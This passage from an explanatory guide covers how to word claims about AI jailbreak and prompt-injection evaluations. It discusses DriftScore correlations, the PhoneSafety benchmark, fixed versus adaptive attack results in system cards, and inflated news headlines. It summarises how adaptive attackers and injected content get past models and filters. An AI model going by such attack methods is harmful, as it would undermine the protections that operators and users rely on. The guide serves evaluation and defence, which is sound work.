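This calculation treats the 12 models as independent, so the interval should be wider if several of them belong to the same family.

Even if the true correlation is 0.8, DriftScore gives only rough predictions. Suppose the 12 ASRs average 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. For a new model with an average DriftScore, the 95% prediction interval for the ASR runs from about 11% to 69%. A developer couldn't use a range that wide to decide whether the model is acceptable, even if these 200 prompts were the only attacks that mattered.

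Several questions remain untested:

- **New models.** The team may have adjusted the formula after seeing results for these 12.
- **Capability.** More capable models may have both lower scores and lower ASRs.
- **Individual prompts.** A correlation across models doesn't show which prompts will succeed on any one of them.
- **Other attacks.** The 200 prompts don't react to the model, and nobody tried to find a model or a prompt that fools the score.
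- **Training.** Lowering a model's DriftScore might not make the model any safer.
- **The judge.** A different judge might change the ASRs, and with them the correlation.

The team can now correct the sentence in three steps. The first is to remove claims about things it didn't measure. It didn't deploy any models, so the second half of the sentence goes. It didn't measure robustness either, so the ASR takes its place:

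> DriftScore reliably predicts language models' attack success rate on 200 published jailbreak prompts.

"Reliably predicts" still suggests that the team forecast results for new models. The second step is to replace the verb with what the team found, and to add the number of models and the interval:

> Across 12 open-weight models, DriftScore correlated with the attack success rate on 200 published jailbreak prompts (r = 0.8, 95% CI 0.42 to 0.94).

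The third step adds the conditions that affect the ASR, and the missing tests that readers are most likely to assume took place:

> Across 12 open-weight models, DriftScore correlated with the attack success rate on 200 published jailbreak prompts (r = 0.8, 95% CI 0.42 to 0.94). We used one response per prompt and one automatic judge. We did not test DriftScore on new models or against adaptive attackers.

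The team could use "predicted" again if it published scores for new models before measuring their ASRs. With ten independent new models and a correlation of 0.7, the interval would be 0.13 to 0.92. The team could then say that DriftScore predicted the new ASRs better than chance, but not that it predicted them accurately.

### How published work words its limits

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, test AI agents that operate smartphones. Their benchmark, PhoneSafety, contains 700 moments from real phone sessions when the next action could do harm, such as when a payment screen is open. At each moment, the agent chooses one action, which counts as safe, unsafe or not useful. The researchers describe the benchmark as a complement to live studies of long interactions and adaptive attacks, not a replacement.

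They also warn readers not to treat their main table as a simple leaderboard, and AutoGLM 9B's results show why. The agent chose the unsafe action in only 9.5% of cases, the second-lowest rate of the eight agents, but it chose the safe action in only 19.0% and did nothing useful in the other 71.5%.

Tang and colleagues are less careful in a section heading, where they state that general capability does not predict safe choices. They base this partly on a correlation of 0.239 between success on ordinary phone tasks and the share of an agent's relevant actions that were safe. With only eight agents, Fisher's method gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.56 to 0.81, so the true relationship could be strong. When recalculated from their published figures without one agent, AutoGLM, the correlation rises to 0.71.

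They write in the abstract that stronger general ability does not *reliably* imply safer choices, and results from two agents are enough to support that. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 had almost the same success rate on ordinary tasks, at 53.0% and 52.8%, but 88.0% of Claude's relevant actions were safe, compared with only 31.4% of MobileAgent's. *SKIN-DEEP* has the opposite problem, because it limits its claims carefully in the body but makes a stronger claim in the abstract.

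A survey of 373 evaluation studies includes an audit of ten models, presented explicitly as an illustration and not a ranking. The audit combines public figures from different protocols, and 13 of its 70 basic values are estimates. It lists directly reported figures for 100-attempt attacks on only two of the ten models. These details are more useful than a general warning about limitations because readers can tell from them which figures to distrust.

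### Fixed and adaptive results in system cards

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, a published report on the model's abilities and safety, includes both fixed and adaptive tests of prompt injection. The fixed test is the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that red-teams AI models. It contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions that worked well across several models. The adaptive test uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The Shade figures below are for models without Anthropic's filters for injected text.

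| | IPI: chance of success within 15 attempts | Shade: successful attempts | Shade: scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the fixed benchmark but worse against Shade. Shade's larger number of attempts can't explain its success against Fable 5.1, because a single Shade attempt succeeded 9.26% of the time on average, while 15 attempts with benchmark attacks had a 0.3% chance of success on coding tasks.

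Anthropic's wording fits these results. Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 its most robust model "on this benchmark". Across all the tests, it claims only that Fable 5.1 matched or improved on Fable 5.

Anthropic calls the threat model deliberately permissive because the attacker optimises against the test scenarios and gets many attempts. But Gray Swan trained the attacker on earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones. An attacker trained on Fable 5.1 might do better, so the result is a lower bound on what even this method could achieve.

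The figures also describe a product that contains two models. When a safety classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 can answer instead, which happened in about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs on the benchmark. Anthropic concludes that this fallback does not reduce robustness in these tests, because attacks succeeded in 1 of 1,653 runs with the fallback and 4 of 5,471 without it. This evidence is weak because there were only five successes, and most of the fallbacks were in coding, where the benchmark's attacks rarely worked anyway. Comparing only coding runs, with and without the fallback, would be fairer.

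A claim about a benchmark should also name the version. Anthropic reported Opus 5's IPI result within 15 attempts as 2.0% in the model's July card and 4.8% in September. Between those reports, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the results began to include the fallback. Comparing Fable 5.1's 1.0% with the July figure would understate the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

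### How claims grow when people repeat them

In the July card, Anthropic called Opus 5 its most robust *Opus-class* model. Willison (2026) quotes a broader claim by Anthropic's Boris Cherny that Opus 5 is "our least prompt injectable model yet". The card's tables don't support the broader claim, because Sonnet 5 did better in both the coding and browser tests without additional safeguards.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* makes a stronger claim in its headline. The article cites a test of 129 browser scenarios in which no attack succeeded, even with ten attempts at each. But the product was running in auto mode, which filters both what the model reads and what it tries to do. Without these filters, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 scenarios. Auto mode also reduced the number for Mythos 5 from 71 to zero, so the filters probably account for most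 of the result.

Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero successes could still mean a true success rate of up to 2.3%. In September, Anthropic said the attacks in its browser test came from testing the older Opus 4.7. If the July test used the same attacks, they weren't tailored to Opus 5 or to auto mode. An accurate headline would have been "No attack in Anthropic's browser test got past Opus 5 with its filters on."

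A claim that a model resisted attack also has to identify the attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces a model trained to attack other models. That model succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. A tester who had used only the human red-teamers could have accurately reported that the target resisted their attacks in 87% of scenarios, but that figure would have been badly misleading about other attackers.

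Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) gives a much lower figure for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. But OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models, so the figure measures resistance to an attacker OpenAI had trained against. On the July version of IPI, which hides other people's attacks in the material an agent reads, Anthropic reported that a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. Both figures can be right because they describe different attacks.

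The task and the number of attempts also matter. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Even a short label can state the number of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* labels its chemical and biological misuse results "Chance of a break within one attempt", which makes them harder to mistake for evidence of resistance to a persistent attacker.

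"We found no successful attack" is a fair claim if readers can see how thorough the search was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the company has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak", which correctly describes a search without claiming that no such jailbreak exists. How reassuring the statement is depends on who searched, for how long and with what access.

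### Which decisions each result can support

A fixed-protocol result is enough for three kinds of decision:

- **Screening.** A developer can reject a model that clearly fails a relevant fixed test without running an adaptive one. The screen should remove only clear failures, because the top scorer may not be the best choice. In July, Sonnet 5 had an IPI rate of 5.9% against Opus 5's 2.0%, so a developer who kept only the leader would have dropped the model that did better in the coding and browser tests.
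- **Regression alarms.** A sudden rise in failures on the same prompts is a good reason to stop an update and investigate. This works even when a benchmark has become too easy to separate good models. Anthropic stopped reporting one older benchmark because Claude models were at or near the maximum score, but a new model that suddenly did badly on it would still be a warning.
- **Choosing what to test next.** Most successful IPI attacks on Fable 5.1 involved graphical computer use, so that is a sensible place to send red-teamers. A low rate is not a reason to skip a task, since coding looked safe on the benchmark and Shade then succeeded in 31 of 40 coding scenarios.

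A decision to release a model or remove a safeguard needs adaptive evidence if people are likely to attack the resulting system. The test has to cover the configuration that users will get. In the browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios without auto mode and in none with it. That is enough for an operator to reject removing auto mode, despite the model's 2.0% on IPI. If no attack had succeeded without auto mode, the operator would still need to know whether an attacker who worked on that exact configuration could succeed.

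Even if its users are trustworthy, an agent that reads email or web pages can be attacked by anyone who can send it a message or put text on a page it reads. A fixed test of ordinary behaviour may be enough for a tool that reads only material its operator controls and whose users have no reason to misuse it.

Adaptive evidence alone isn't enough to decide whether to release a model either. Shade still succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 18 of 40 scenarios with Anthropic's filters on. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a success would do and whether a real attacker could make 200 attempts without anyone noticing. The developer should decide what attack success rate is acceptable before seeing the result.

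A good adaptive result doesn't make up for a bad fixed one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's most advanced models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Since a real attacker can use whichever method works, a developer deciding whether to release a model should go by the worse of the two results for each kind of task.
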